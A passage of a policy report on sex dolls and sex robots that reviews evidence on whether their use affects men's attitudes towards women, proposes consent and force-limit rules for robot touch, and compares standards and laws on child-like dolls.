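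The study's abstract nevertheless reports that owners scored lower on sexual aggression. That result comes from a regression that used 20 characteristics to predict which men owned a doll. Each extra point on the aggression scale was associated with roughly half the odds of owning one (an odds ratio of 0.52). The regression compares men who are alike in everything else the researchers measured, including their beliefs about women, so it is a poor test of rehearsal. If dolls make men more aggressive by first making them see women as objects, comparing owners and non-owners who see women as objects to the same degree would leave out that harm. The plain comparison is the better guide here, although it doesn't account for the owners being older and more often divorced or separated.

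Harper and colleagues also checked whether the link between dolls and aggression depended on a man's other traits. Owners reported less proclivity for aggression than non-owners only among men who scored low on the belief that the world is dangerous or that the male sex drive is uncontrollable. Men with average or high scores reported more proclivity, and among them owners and non-owners did not differ. This fits badly with substitution, which predicts the largest benefit for the men most inclined to offend. The researchers ran this check on every trait they had measured, so one or two such patterns could have turned up by chance.

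### What a study of this size can miss

A finding of no difference means little unless the study was large enough to detect one. Psychologists often express the difference between two groups in standard deviations, written *d*. For groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the smallest difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, is approximately

d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

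With 158 owners and 135 non-owners, the study could reliably detect only differences of about a third of a standard deviation or more. The smallest such difference is d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/158 + 1/135) = 2.80 × 0.117 = 0.33, where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

Harper and colleagues had decided that any difference of 0.26 or more would be worth attention. They had about a 60% chance of detecting a difference of exactly 0.26, and would have needed about 233 men in each group to raise that chance to 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.15, which they class as small, they would have needed about 700 in each.

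Small differences can matter when the concern is a dangerous minority. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve and that this minority is the most aggressive 5% of non-owners. If owning a doll raised every score by 0.2 standard deviations, about 7.4% of owners would pass the same mark, nearly 1.5 times the share of non-owners. The study would probably have missed a difference of that size. Real scores on this scale do not follow a bell curve, so the figures are only illustrative, but they show why finding "no difference" in 293 men cannot rule out carry-over.

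### Owners who treat the doll as a partner

In their 2022 survey of 217 doll owners, Jeanne Desbuleux and Johannes Fuss compared the 104 who regarded the doll as a sex toy with the 113 who regarded it as a partner. The owners were about 43 years old on average and nearly 92% were men, according to PsyPost's *Researchers astonished by the number of individuals who consider dolls* (2022). Those who regarded the doll as a partner were moderately more hostile to women and credited the doll with more human qualities. Owners who saw more human qualities in the doll also tended to see women as objects, and that attitude accounted statistically for part of their hostility.

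DocCheck's *Frauenbild Puppe statt Partnerin* reports that almost 24% of the owners told researchers the doll had changed their behaviour towards women. Men who lived with a doll as a partner, in particular, felt more independent of women, had less interest in a real relationship, and found real women's bodies less attractive. Nearly 9% of the respondents gave sexist or objectifying answers, and about 6% said their view of women had improved.

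These answers are a better match for Gutiu's prediction that users will withdraw from people than for her prediction that users will mistreat people, but they don't establish either. The survey had no comparison group of people without dolls, and Desbuleux told PsyPost that the dolls may "merely reflect a sexualized and objectifying society".

Interviews give some idea of how the attitudes arise. Lievesley and colleagues interviewed nine male doll owners, aged 21 to 68, for an average of 84 minutes each. One said his dolls would never criticise him, talk behind his back or cheat on him. Another liked being able to relax at home without a woman being negative. The researchers connect such remarks with a history of bad relationships, which would mean the distrust of women came before the purchase.

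Withdrawal may also be temporary. Döring and colleagues describe a 48-year-old actuary, twice divorced, who had treated a RealDoll as his girlfriend for two years when he told his psychoanalyst. During therapy he gained confidence, gave up the doll and went back to relationships with women. He is a single patient and had professional help, so his case shows only that a doll need not end a man's interest in people.

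*Child-like sex dolls* (2024), a review of law, evidence and ethics, describes an online survey in which owners said they masturbated less and watched less pornography after getting a doll. This suggests that the doll replaced other solitary sex, but it is not evidence that the doll replaced assault.

### Why owners' answers cannot establish cause

The men in these surveys are self-selected, since they chose both to buy a doll and to take part. In *A methodological reckoning for the empirical study of sex doll and sex robot issues*, Hanson criticises the field's reliance on members of doll forums, who are easy to reach and are mostly heterosexual men. Forums cater to owners and prospective owners, so researchers who recruit there rarely reach people who use a doll without owning one, such as customers of doll brothels. Men who have stopped using their dolls, or who bought them for a purpose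 they would not discuss, are also less likely to be on the forums.

Owners also have a reason to give reassuring answers, because campaigners want to ban what they own, and Harper and colleagues advertised their survey as a test of whether society's beliefs about doll owners were accurate. The survey was anonymous, which should help. But 32 people were excluded from the analysis because they left all the questions about sexual aggression blank. That is a large number compared with the 158 owners who were included, and nobody knows how those 32 would have answered.

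Reverse causation is also possible, meaning that existing attitudes may lead people to buy dolls. In the thesis *Sex and Friendship with Robots*, Leshner found that hostile sexism and a preference for social hierarchy predicted interest in sex with robots. PsyPost's *Sexist men show a greater interest in robosexuality, study finds* describes a study by Leshner and Jessica Johnson in which 223 Canadian undergraduates considered hypothetical robots. Since the robots were hypothetical, they cannot have caused the sexism. If the same pattern holds among buyers, owners will look more sexist than other men in surveys even if the product has no effect on them.

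A national survey can find users without going through the forums. Desbuleux, Desbuleux and Fuss (2025), in *Prevalence of first- and second-wave digisexualities in Germany*, questioned 3,564 people chosen to match the German population by age, gender and region. About 139 of them (3.9%) had used a highly realistic sex doll or a sex robot. Finding 700 users this way would take about 18,000 respondents, which would be expensive but feasible. Users scored higher for compulsive sexual behaviour, but so did people who watched pornography or sent sexual messages, and the strongest correlation was with casual sex through dating apps. Presumably people with strong sexual urges seek out all of these things, and a larger survey alone could not distinguish this from an effect of the doll.

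### Experiments with real robots

Döring and colleagues searched the literature in August 2019 and found no study using an actual doll or robot. They found 29 academic publications on sex dolls and 98 on sex robots, most of them theoretical. Five of the doll publications reported empirical studies of use, based on surveys or on what people had written online.

The newer owner surveys do not settle the question, and no published experiment appears to have given people a sex doll or sex robot and then measured how they treated others. Among the nearest work, *Acceptance of sex dolls and robots as a function of their appearance, intended use, and age* reports how 275 people in one study and 222 in another judged dolls and robots, so its results concern public opinion, not users. A Stanford team used a real robot, a small Nao with no sexual features, and asked volunteers to touch or point at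 13 parts of its body while the researchers measured the electrical conductance of their skin, according to SiliconANGLE's *It's official* (2016). Conductance was highest when they touched the places where a person's genitals or buttocks would be. People evidently responded to the robot's body as if it had some social meaning, though skin conductance also rises with embarrassment.

Carry-over should be stronger if men respond to a robot as they respond to a woman. Jessica Szczuka of the University of Duisburg-Essen tested a small part of this by tracking where heterosexual men looked. *Men display different patterns of visual attention toward women and sexualized robots* (Dolan, 2020) reports her finding that they did not look at female-looking robots as they looked at women, even when the robots were very human-like. This is only slight evidence against the idea that men rehearse with robots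 how they will treat women, because a man can look at a robot differently and still get used to having his orders obeyed.

### From silent dolls to robots that talk and remember

Harper and colleagues finished recruiting doll owners in 2020, four years before WMDoll began connecting its dolls to language models, so their results cannot cover the AI dolls now on sale. Their sample may include a few early interactive dolls, because they did not ask what type each man had.

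A talking robot probably influences its owner more than a silent doll does. With the robot, unlike the doll, he can practise asking, ignoring an answer or wearing down a reluctant partner, and its replies reward some of his habits and discourage others. The influence could be good or bad, depending on how the robot responds, which is why Peeters and Haselager hope to use refusals as training.

Memory and speech also make the machine easier to treat as a person. In 47 interviews with 29 doll owners and users, Dehnert found that they sustained an illusion of being cared for, partly through their own imagination. With an AI doll, the language model generates some of what they would otherwise have to imagine. Fullerton reports that RealDoll intends to share its robots' memory with handheld sex toys as well as with the phone app, so an owner could keep the same character across products.

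In the survey by Desbuleux and Fuss, owners who humanised their dolls were more hostile. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) found a related pattern in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, which randomly assigned 183 people either to text with a companion chatbot or to play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days. The chatbot had no significant effect on participants' social lives or relationships overall, but those who anthropomorphised it more reported a greater impact on how they dealt with family and friends. They also tended to want company more, which may explain the difference better than the chatbot does.

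The trial is the best available model for studying carry-over, but it was small. By the formula above, a trial with two groups of about 91 could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.41 standard deviations. Ten minutes of texting a day is also much milder than living with a talking robot. Other chatbot research does not make up for these limits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) discusses the two strongest studies of whether AI companions replace human company, a four-week trial and a 12-month survey, but neither had a comparison group without AI.

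The results on silent dolls are a poor guide to robots. They make it unlikely that owning a doll makes ordinary men obviously dangerous, and it would be surprising if an AI doll did. But they do not rule out a smaller effect, or one that depends on conversation.

### A study that could decide the question

Harper and colleagues propose recruiting buyers through manufacturers or shops, measuring their attitudes at the time of purchase and following them up at regular intervals. This would establish whether owners already differed from other men before the doll arrived, but it would not separate the doll's effect from everything else in a buyer's life. A man who buys a doll after a divorce might become more or less bitter over the following year even without it.

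Random assignment would solve that problem, but Harper and colleagues expect ethics committees to object to giving dolls to men who do not own them. A trial could avoid the objection by recruiting only men who have already ordered an AI doll. Researchers would randomly assign each man a doll that can talk from the start or one that stays silent for the first six months. They could also randomly choose which of the talking dolls refuse requests to act out rape, which would test the rule proposed in the previous section. To learn the effect of having a doll at all, they could delay delivery to some buyers, chosen at random.

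In four experiments with 675 participants, Wisman and Thomas (*Objects of Desire*) found that sexual arousal by itself temporarily makes men more inclined to objectify women. A questionnaire filled in just after a session with a robot would pick up this temporary effect, so researchers should wait at least a day. They also should not rely on the owner's word alone. They could observe how he behaves towards a stranger in a laboratory conversation, or ask a partner or ex-partner, provided the owner and that person both agree.

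Sexual offences would be too rare for a trial to count. If, for illustration, one man in 200 committed one in a given year, a trial would need about 4,700 men in each group to detect a doubling. A trial measuring attitudes and everyday conduct would need far fewer. To detect a difference of 0.26 standard deviations, 350 in each group would be enough, even if a third dropped out. RealDoll's twelve testers would be too few. A manufacturer with thousands of customers could recruit enough participants, but the results might damage its sales.

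### Harm and degradation are separate claims

Some critics claim, as Sparrow does, that a machine built as an always-available woman is degrading in itself. Research on carry-over has no bearing on this claim, so these critics would keep their view whatever such a trial found, and could reasonably do so.

Harper and Lievesley reconstruct Danaher's case for criminalising robots that replicate rape from the premises that the law may punish morally wrong conduct even when it harms nobody, and that acting out rape with a robot is morally wrong. They object that he never properly explains why sex with a machine should count as rape, which is a fair challenge to the second premise. But they also argue that treating a doll, or women, as objects cannot be immoral if it has no effect on anyone's behaviour. That follows only if an act's effects alone determine whether it is wrong, which is the point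 in dispute.

Critics are mistaken when they treat the offensiveness of a product as evidence that it causes violence. Even if every sex robot on sale were degrading to women, that would not settle whether any woman was less safe as a result.

The distinction affects which conduct rules a lawmaker can justify now. The refusal rule in the previous section would still be justified if a trial found no carry-over. But a ban on selling sex robots to men with convictions for sexual violence depends on an untested prediction about behaviour. A legislature that adopts such a ban before there is evidence should give it an expiry date.

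## Asking the user's permission before the robot touches them

A conduct rule can require a robot to obtain contact permission before touching its user. Contact permission is the user's active agreement to be touched by the robot, which the user can withdraw. Unlike the user, the robot has no will, so it only simulates refusal when it declines sex.

A vibrator does nothing until someone picks it up, so it needs no rule about asking permission. *An Investigation of Responses to Robot-Initiated Touch in a Nursing Context* (Chen, King and colleagues, 2013) classifies touch by who begins it. Someone who strokes PARO, the robot seal, begins the touch, whereas a robot nurse that reaches out to wash an arm begins it itself. Sex with a robot involves both kinds. The user starts the encounter, but a machine like Somnia's planned Model L would then change position on its own, putting its weight and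 hands somewhere new each time.

### Kinds of consent

Researchers who study human-robot interaction have borrowed their terms for consent from the law of intentional torts, which covers deliberate wrongs that one person can sue another for, such as battery and false imprisonment. *When Exceptions are the Norm* (Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz, 2019) describes the kinds of consent in the table. The robot examples were added for this report.

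| Kind | Meaning | Between people | With a robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual, express | The person is willing and puts it in words | A diner tells the waiter he may take the plate | "Yes, you can hold my hand" |
| Actual, inferred | The person is willing and their conduct shows it | A guest hears "may I?" and holds out his arms so that the head waiter can take his coat | The user leans into the robot's open arms |
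| Apparent | The person is unwilling, but the other reasonably believes otherwise | A nurse takes the blood pressure of a patient who, unknown to her, hates being touched | The user nods at the television and the robot's software counts it as a yes |
| Presumed | The person has not agreed but would if asked | A passer-by pushes a child out of the way of a car | The robot catches a user who is falling |
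| Constructive | The law allows the act despite objections | A police officer makes a driver wait at the scene of an accident | None that a home robot needs |
| Reluctant | The person goes along without wanting to | A taxi passenger stays silent on a route that brings back a trauma | The user accepts a hug because saying no feels rude |

A robot should need actual consent for intimate touch. Express consent is much safer than consent inferred from posture, because software interprets words better. Presumed consent can cover emergencies such as a fall.

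A manufacturer should be responsible when its robot mistakes what a user says for consent. Apparent consent would be the most convenient kind of consent for manufacturers, because in tort law it protects someone who made an honest and reasonable mistake. A company could argue that the user said something that sounded like a yes. But a robot has no beliefs, so it can't make an honest mistake, and the company chose the speech recogniser and knows its error rate.

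Two other legal principles apply well to robots. Consent covers only the act in question. As Sarathy and colleagues note, a guest who hands over his coat has not agreed to a pat-down. And in some cases consent is no defence. In Massachusetts, a person who injures a sexual partner with a dangerous weapon may be criminally liable even if the partner agreed to its use. By analogy, a robot's limit on force should hold even when the user asks for more.

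### Why it is hard to give informed consent to a robot

Doctors and researchers must meet a stricter standard, informed consent, which requires that the person understand what they are agreeing to. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues argue in *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) that social robots make this standard very hard to meet. They worry that a robot's smile, gaze and hesitation trigger responses that people evolved for dealing with one another. A robot that holds eye contact seems to be paying attention when it is only tracking a face. Users can know this and still respond, just as they grieve for characters in films.

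In one experiment, a robot urged people to continue a menial task whenever they tried to quit, even though the researchers had told them they could stop at any time. Almost half obeyed. Some said they saw no point in arguing because they did not think the robot could respond to anything unexpected. They felt social pressure from the robot and also made allowances for it as a machine, and both led them to comply. Anyone designing a permission rule has to assume that a fair number of users will say yes if a robot asks again after they refuse.

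Berzuk and colleagues also look at contract law. A contract requires a "meeting of the minds", in which both sides understand the essence of the deal, and courts presume that people who deal face to face know whom they are dealing with. A lifelike robot makes that presumption less reliable. Its body also suggests limits that the robot does not have, since a robot that closes its eyes may still be watching through a camera somewhere else.

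They draw on tort law to propose a duty on the business. Because a bar profits from selling drink, and drink lowers its customers' guard, the law requires the bar to take steps to keep them safe. A company that uses a friendly face to lower people's guard would owe them a similar duty. This is a better basis for a touch rule than warnings in the manual, because it requires the manufacturer to build a robot that makes refusing easy. Their legal material is Canadian, with much from Britain and the United States, and they acknowledge that other jurisdictions will differ.

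A robot's social cues don't make every yes to it worthless. If they did, no adult could agree to a hug from one, and consent between people would also be in doubt, since people smile at each other on purpose all the time. Still, a robot should ask for permission in a plain voice, without pleading or showing disappointment, and accept a no the first time.

### What happened when robots touched people

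Chen and colleagues ran the most useful experiment. Their two-armed robot, Cody, reached out to each of 56 people, wiped the person's forearm with a flat, hand-shaped plate covered in towelling, and withdrew. It made the same movement every time, 14 centimetres one way and 14 centimetres back. Half the participants heard that the robot was cleaning the arm and half that it was comforting them. Within each half, the robot spoke to some people before touching them and to others only afterwards.

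People responded more favourably when the stated reason for the robot's touch was cleaning rather than comfort. More of those in the comfort group agreed that they would have preferred the robot not to touch them, although the sensation was identical. The reason given for a touch evidently matters as well as the pressure. Even so, every participant let the robot touch them again.

The researchers had also expected people to prefer a warning, but they found the opposite. They say the reason remains unclear. The robot's voice may have startled people, or its slow reach, which took about seven seconds, may already have been warning enough.

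This result is not evidence against asking permission, because a warning gives no chance to refuse. The participants had also volunteered, had heard the risks read from a script, and had an experimenter beside them ready to press a stop button. At home, the robot's question has to get the user's consent, explain the risks, and give the user a way to stop the robot. The result does suggest that a sudden voice is a bad way to begin.

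Mazursky, DeVoe and Sebo (2022), in *Physical Touch from a Robot Caregiver*, showed 163 Americans videos of a robot with a young male patient. Viewers rated the appropriateness of the robot's touch on a scale from one to nine. They gave it 7.3 when the robot was taking the patient's temperature and 4.5 when it patted his arm to comfort him. The viewers, whose average age was about 30, were not touched themselves.

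Their other results are more favourable to touch. Viewers found the robot slightly warmer and more competent when it touched the patient, and the effect came mainly from the small, human-shaped Nao. Touch made no difference to the ratings of Stretch, a machine-like robot with a single arm. Mazursky and colleagues also cite earlier work in which touch made a robot seem more trustworthy even when people considered the touch inappropriate. Chen and colleagues describe a Japanese experiment in which people kept working at a dull task for significantly longer when a robot had touched and wiped their hands.

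Touch can make people like a robot and comply with its requests, whether or not they welcomed the touch, so a manufacturer cannot use satisfied customers as evidence that its robot asked permission properly. For the same reason, a robot should never touch someone to get a yes, for example by stroking a hand while asking for a kiss.

Neither experiment compared a robot that waits for an answer with one that touches the person without waiting. Both concerned health care, where touch usually has a practical purpose. Companion robots mostly offer comforting touch, which people in both studies liked less, so the case for asking first is stronger for companion robots than for robot nurses.

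### A permission sequence

Suppose a companion robot's software selects a hug for its owner, who is sitting on the sofa after a bad day. A rule could require seven steps.

1. **Announce.** With its arms still down, the robot states the touch, the part of the body and the reason: "I can put an arm round your shoulders, for comfort." *Mirror Skin* would add a visual cue. It turns the robot's skin into a mirror-like display of where contact is about to happen, which would also help a deaf user.
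2. **Ask.** The robot asks one question about one touch, and its arms stay down until it has an answer.
3. **Receive active confirmation.** The owner says yes, presses a button or places a hand on the robot's palm. Silence, laughter and a change of subject all count as no.
4. **Touch within force limits.** The arm moves slowly enough for the owner to lean away. Cody's hand travelled along the arm at about four centimetres a second.
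5. **Watch for withdrawal.** The robot listens for "stop" and similar words and monitors whether the owner pushes, pulls away or goes rigid.
6. **Stop.** The robot lets go and moves back. It does not ask why.
7. **Ask again after a pause.** The yes expires with the hug. After a no or a withdrawal, the robot leaves the subject alone for a set time, perhaps until the next day, unless the owner raises it.

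The fifth step is the hardest to build. *The Six Hug Commandments* (2021) requires a human-sized hugging robot to detect reliably when a person wants to be released, wherever their arms are. A person whose arms are pinned cannot pat the robot on the back to ask for release. This kind of sensing works best where the designers know in advance which parts of the robot and the person will touch. According to *Requirement-Driven Design of Whole-Body Social Tactile Sensing via Virtual Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), enabling robots to sense and interpret social touch anywhere on the body remains an open challenge. Model L's planned sensors, in the breasts, hips and vagina, would detect the user's enjoyment better than they would detect a hand pushing against the robot's shoulder.

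When a user says "stop", the robot has to end the contact. A robot that freezes with its arms round someone is still holding them, and one that goes limp on top of someone is worse. The robot needs enough reserve power to end the contact even when its battery is nearly empty. If the power fails completely, its joints should be loose enough for the user to push them apart.

A required pause after each refusal keeps the robot from wearing the user down with repeated requests, as a user can do to a robot that refuses at random. Suppose a tired user has a 70% chance of refusing each request. A robot that may ask again immediately would get a yes within three requests about two-thirds of the time.

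Asking before every movement would ruin sex. Instead, the user could choose a range of touches at the start of each session. The robot would ask again only before going outside that range, and would stop completely if the user withdrew permission even once. In *Ethical Considerations When Constructing Participatory Design Protocols for Social Robots*, Zytko and Louie (2022) imagine robots as mediators that help people exchange consent to sex, and warn researchers against imposing their own preferred procedure on people who see consent differently. Their warning applies here too, because some users cannot speak or find direct questions about sex distressing. These users need another way to give or refuse permission, and designers can learn what works only by asking them.

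### Force limits in the safety standards

The fourth step needs numbers, but the published standards supply few. The International Organization for Standardization's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), better known as ISO 13482, covers personal care robots that move about as servants, physically assist people, or carry them. Its scope includes applications with physical contact, but it states that no exhaustive and internationally recognised data on pain or injury limits existed for impacts such as collisions when it came out.

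This 2014 edition remains current, although ISO has marked it for revision. The second edition, ISO's *Robotics*, widens the scope to service robots in general and was still a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026. An earlier draft, on which national bodies voted in late 2024, has clauses on physical contact, force control, stopping, mental stress and data privacy. It defines "allowed contact" as any contact with the robot "that is permitted by the manufacturer". This definition helps engineers separate the contacts they designed from accidents, but it leaves out the permission of the person being touched. A robot's hug could therefore count as allowed contact even if the person had just said no.

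ISO's companion guide, *Application of ISO 13482*, describes force-control tests for intended and unintended contact, which a laboratory could use to measure a robot's hug. *Collaborative applications*, a separate document on measuring contact force and pressure, covers robots in professional use and excludes consumer robots, though it allows others to use its methods.

Products for sexual use have a standard of their own, ISO's *Sex toys* (2021), or ISO 3533. This first edition is also the current one, and ISO has had it under periodic review since 15 July 2026. It applies to manufactured products meant to touch the genitals or anus, which would seem to include the inserts of a sex robot. Some of its requirements transfer easily:

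- A product that encloses the genitals must be safe for the user to remove, if necessary with household tools such as pliers. A robot's embrace deserves at least as easy an exit.
- Removable parts that could cause harm by coming loose must lock in place. The standard's own example is a sex machine with replaceable dildos.
- Any change to the product requires a new risk evaluation. Somnia's plan to add positions by wireless update would trigger this each time.

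ISO's clauses on mechanical hazards cover retention in the body, enclosure and moving parts, but set no maximum force. ISO also notes that users may be too embarrassed to report problems, so manufacturers will hear about fewer injuries than occur.

Designers have to rely on figures from individual experiments. Cody kept its force between one and three newtons (three newtons is about the weight of 300 grams) and stopped if the force passed 30. Chen and colleagues cite a skin-care robot that pressed with 10 newtons without causing pain, and a mouth-rehabilitation robot with a cut-off of 39.2 newtons. Those figures concern small areas of skin. The lightest planned Model L weighs 22 kilograms, so its full weight would press on a user with about 216 newtons, seven times Cody's cut-off, even without any force from its motors. That may be comfortable when spread over the chest and hips, but the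 same weight on the throat could kill. A usable limit for sex robots therefore has to specify pressure for each part of the body and prohibit pressure on some parts altogether.

### Where the sequence fails

**Misheard speech.** Suppose an owner refuses two requests a day and the recogniser mistakes one refusal in a hundred for agreement. The robot would then make about seven unwanted touches a year. Requiring a button press as well as a spoken yes would prevent most of them. Any word that might be "stop" should end the contact, because a false alarm only interrupts a hug. The recogniser for that word should also run on the robot, because delays like those reporters noticed at the U1's launch, though only awkward in conversation, are dangerous when someone is trying to get free.

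**Silence.** People sometimes say nothing because they have frozen in fear or are being polite, like the taxi passenger in the table. A robot that continues until it hears an objection would treat them as willing. Treating silence as a no solves this problem before a touch but not during one, because most people who enjoy a hug are also silent. A robot can reduce the risk by keeping hugs short and letting go unless the user holds on.

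The easiest way to comply with a permission rule is to have the user tick a box once, during setup, that says "I agree to physical interaction." Berzuk and colleagues describe such take-it-or-leave-it agreements as contracts of adhesion and note that courts seldom interfere with them. "Physical interaction" is as vague as "tissue removal", which the patient in their medical example agreed to without realising that the surgeon would take out a whole organ. A rule can make such a box ineffective by providing that every agreement expires at the end of the session and that the robot must ask before it first uses a touch added by a software update.

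**Intoxication.** Between people, sex with someone very drunk is wrong partly because one person takes advantage of the other. When a drunk owner is alone with a sex robot, nobody is taking advantage of him unless the robot is also used to sell him things. The danger is mostly physical, because he may be slow to push the robot off or may vomit while lying under it. The robot cannot reliably tell that he is drunk, since a stroke can also cause slurred speech. It would be better to let the owner set limits while sober that no one can loosen until the next day. The robot could also avoid lying on top of anyone who is slow to answer its questions, whatever the cause.

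Permission has to come from the person the robot will touch. The owner cannot give it for a visitor or a sleeping partner, and a car dealer cannot give it for customers who walk past a U1. If two people are in the room, a microphone alone cannot establish which of them said yes. To match the voice to the body, the robot probably needs a camera, which means recording the bystander, and that requires separate consent. If the robot cannot make the match, it should not touch anyone. It should never touch a child intimately, no matter who gives permission.

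### A care-home resident with dementia

In *Care Robots with Sexual Assistance Functions*, Bendel (2020) notes that people in nursing homes have sexual needs but very little privacy. Bendel thinks that residents, staff and relatives would be unlikely to accept sex robots and dolls, which are highly sexualised and aimed mainly at men. Care robots could help more discreetly. A robot arm could fetch a sex toy, hold it in position for someone who can't, and clean it afterwards, so that the resident need not ask a nurse or relative. Human-shaped care robots could also hug residents or lie beside them, though Bendel doubts how much comfort this would bring.

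Suppose an 82-year-old widow with moderate dementia and severe arthritis tells a carer that she can no longer use her vibrator, and her care home has a robot arm that could hold it. Bendel's main safeguard is that the use must be voluntary. Because she has dementia, the home has to establish whether it would be.

Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, care home staff must assume that an adult can make a decision unless someone shows otherwise, and capacity is judged for each decision at the time it is made. A resident may be unable to manage her money but still able to decide about a vibrator. She may also be able to decide in the morning but not in the evening, so the home should offer the robot when she is at her clearest. The Act lets nobody consent to sexual relations on another person's behalf. It was not written with robots in mind, but the same principle should apply, so if she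 cannot decide, the robot should not be used, even if her son agrees to it. Nor should he be able to veto her own decision because the idea upsets him, which Bendel expects some relatives to try.

A carer she trusts would explain the arm to her in a few words, show her the toy and leave. The robot would then ask her permission and wait. A yes from someone who tends to agree with everything means little, so she should confirm with an act that takes some intention, such as guiding the arm towards herself. She might forget during the session that she agreed, so the robot should say again what it is doing every minute or so, and stop if she seems surprised, pushes at the arm or gives no response.

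She might also mistake the robot for her husband, which would be easy to do if it were a lifelike humanoid with a warm voice in a dim room. She would then be saying yes to him, and consent based on that mistake is worthless. A plain mechanical arm is therefore the better choice for her, even though viewers in the video study liked the human-shaped robot.

Bendel also suggests that when residents ask a robot questions about sex, a carer or doctor might help with the answers in the background without the residents noticing. This is meant to spare residents embarrassment, but it would defeat informed consent. They should know if a person is listening, because they might tell a machine things they would never tell the doctor.

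The home could not run the robot like this for everybody, because assessing each resident takes staff time and a carer must be close enough to answer a call without being in the room. A home that lacks the staff should not offer the service, but could consider the human specialists Bendel lists as an alternative, from sexual counsellors to sex workers. Washing is different because carers may wash a person who lacks capacity if it is in that person's best interests. Cody's successors could therefore wipe the resident's arm on a day when she cannot decide about it, but they should still let her pull it away.

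### China's planned standard

China is the first country in this report to propose requiring robots to get users' permission before touching them. On 2 December 2026, its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced that it would seek comments on a plan for a mandatory national standard, "Humanoid robots: ethical design requirements". Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026) lists what the standard should contain.

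| Subject | Announced requirement |
|---|---|
| Data | Informed authorisation |
| | Automatic protection in private settings |
| | Encrypted storage of biometric features |
| | Deletion of data within a time limit |
| | Irreversible destruction of a robot's data when its owner scraps it |
| Interaction | A continuing reminder, while the robot is on, that it is a robot |
| | Limits on excessive emotional companionship |
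| | The user's active confirmation before intimate physical interaction |
| | A single control that switches off the emotional mode |
| | No inducing of emotional dependence |
| Tracing | A unique code, bound to each robot, that nobody can alter |
| Algorithms, social fairness, responsibility | Design rules, without announced details |
| Management | A framework for everyone who develops, makes, operates, supervises or recycles the robots |

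The ministry is also consulting on plans for eight other mandatory standards, including ones for the electrical and mechanical safety of humanoids. The comment period runs from 3 to 9 December.

The ministry has published a proposal to write a standard. No finished text exists, and manufacturers don't have to do anything yet. The Straits Times' *China plans rules to stop people falling for robots* (2026) obscures this by referring to "draft rules". It also gives their release date as 2 November, which is a mistake, since 第一财经, a Chinese business news site, carried the Xinhua dispatch on the evening of 2 December.

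If the standard takes effect, it will have more force than the ISO documents, which companies follow voluntarily unless a law or contract requires them. Chinese law forbids companies to make, sell or import products that fail a mandatory standard. The standard would also cover the U1. It is less clear whether the July measures on anthropomorphic AI services do, because they regulate the service and not the robot's arms.

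The announced wording on touch covers only the third step of the sequence above, and the drafters will have to supply the rest. They need to define "intimate" and decide how long one confirmation lasts. The summary refers to confirmation by the user, which would leave out the visitor on the sofa unless the text counts everyone within reach as a user. It does not mention withdrawing permission. Limits on pressure would belong naturally in the companion standard on mechanical safety. Because the plan covers only humanoids, it would not apply to the robot arm in the care home, which touches people just as intimately.

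## Bans on child-like robots and limits on copying real people

Lawmakers have regulated the appearance of sex dolls and robots much more than their behavior. In several countries, a person can go to prison for owning a child-like sex doll or robot, meaning one with the body, face or presentation of a child. These laws ban the product outright, while rules on refusal and touch would only change how a robot acts. There is much less law on robots that copy a real adult, and most of it predates the robots.

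### The laws compared

No treaty obliges a country to ban child-like dolls. *Exploring different national approaches to prohibiting childlike sex dolls* (Loibl, van der Aa and colleagues, 2023) found that the dolls do not fit easily into the definitions of child pornography in United Nations, Council of Europe and European Union texts. Governments that ban the dolls have therefore either created a new offence or applied an existing one.

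| Jurisdiction | Legal basis | Conduct covered | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Criminal Code, amended in 2019 to class the dolls as child abuse material | Possessing, importing, exporting | 15 years |
| Germany | Section 184l of the Criminal Code, added in 2021 | Making, selling, importing, buying, possessing | 5 years for making or selling, 3 for buying or possessing |
| Norway | Section 311 of the Criminal Code, an older ban on depictions that sexualise children | Acquiring, importing, possessing | 3 years when the Supreme Court ruled in 2019 |
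| England and Wales | Customs Acts of 1876 and 1979, Obscene Publications Act 1959, Postal Services Act 2000 | Importing, selling or distributing, posting | 7 years for importing, 5 for selling, 1 for posting |
| United Kingdom, bill before Parliament | A new offence | Making, buying, selling, owning | 5 years |

Section 235a of Denmark's Criminal Code, added in 2022, bans the possession and distribution of child-like sex dolls. Canada uses its obscenity and child pornography laws against their import and sale. South Korea has allowed imports of adult-like dolls since 2022 but treats child-like ones like child pornography. That was the position in September 2024, when Desbuleux and Fuss published their review, *Child-like sex dolls*.

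The laws differ most over possession. Before 2019, Australian customs officers could seize a child-like doll at the border, but a speaker in the Parliament of South Australia (2019) explained that the law had a gap if they missed it. England and Wales still have that gap, because simple possession is no offence there, according to *Sex Dolls*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors. Prosecutors who charge someone with importing a doll must prove that he knew the goods were prohibited or restricted, and the guidance warns that a suspect may not have known because owning a doll is legal. The offence of posting a doll applies only to the sender. Desbuleux and Fuss point out that possessing a photograph of such a doll could be a crime in the United Kingdom even though possessing the doll is not.

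A bill now in the House of Commons, sponsored by the Liberal Democrat Munira Wilson, would close the gap. Its long title, as given on UK Parliament's *Child-like Sexual Abuse Dolls (Offences) Bill* (2026), also provides for seizing the dolls. The bill passed its second reading on 4 September 2026 with the government's backing, and a committee considered it on 21 October. UK Parliament still listed it as a bill on 5 November. The bill's maximum sentence of five years would be lower than the seven years importers already face, so it would mainly extend the law to people who make or own a doll.

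The United States has no federal ban. On 13 June 2018 the House of Representatives passed the CREEPER Act, which would have prohibited importing, distributing and selling child-like dolls and robots, but the Senate did not pass it. Members introduced a new version in 2023, which had not become law when Desbuleux and Fuss wrote. Some states have acted on their own, including Louisiana, Wisconsin and Washington, according to a Voice Media Group report on a similar Texas bill. A Massachusetts bill would have punished use and possession as well as sale, with fines of up to $10,000 according to BillTrack50's *Prohibiting child sex dolls* (2025). It failed on 26 March 2026, according to LegiList's *An Act prohibiting child sex dolls* (2025).

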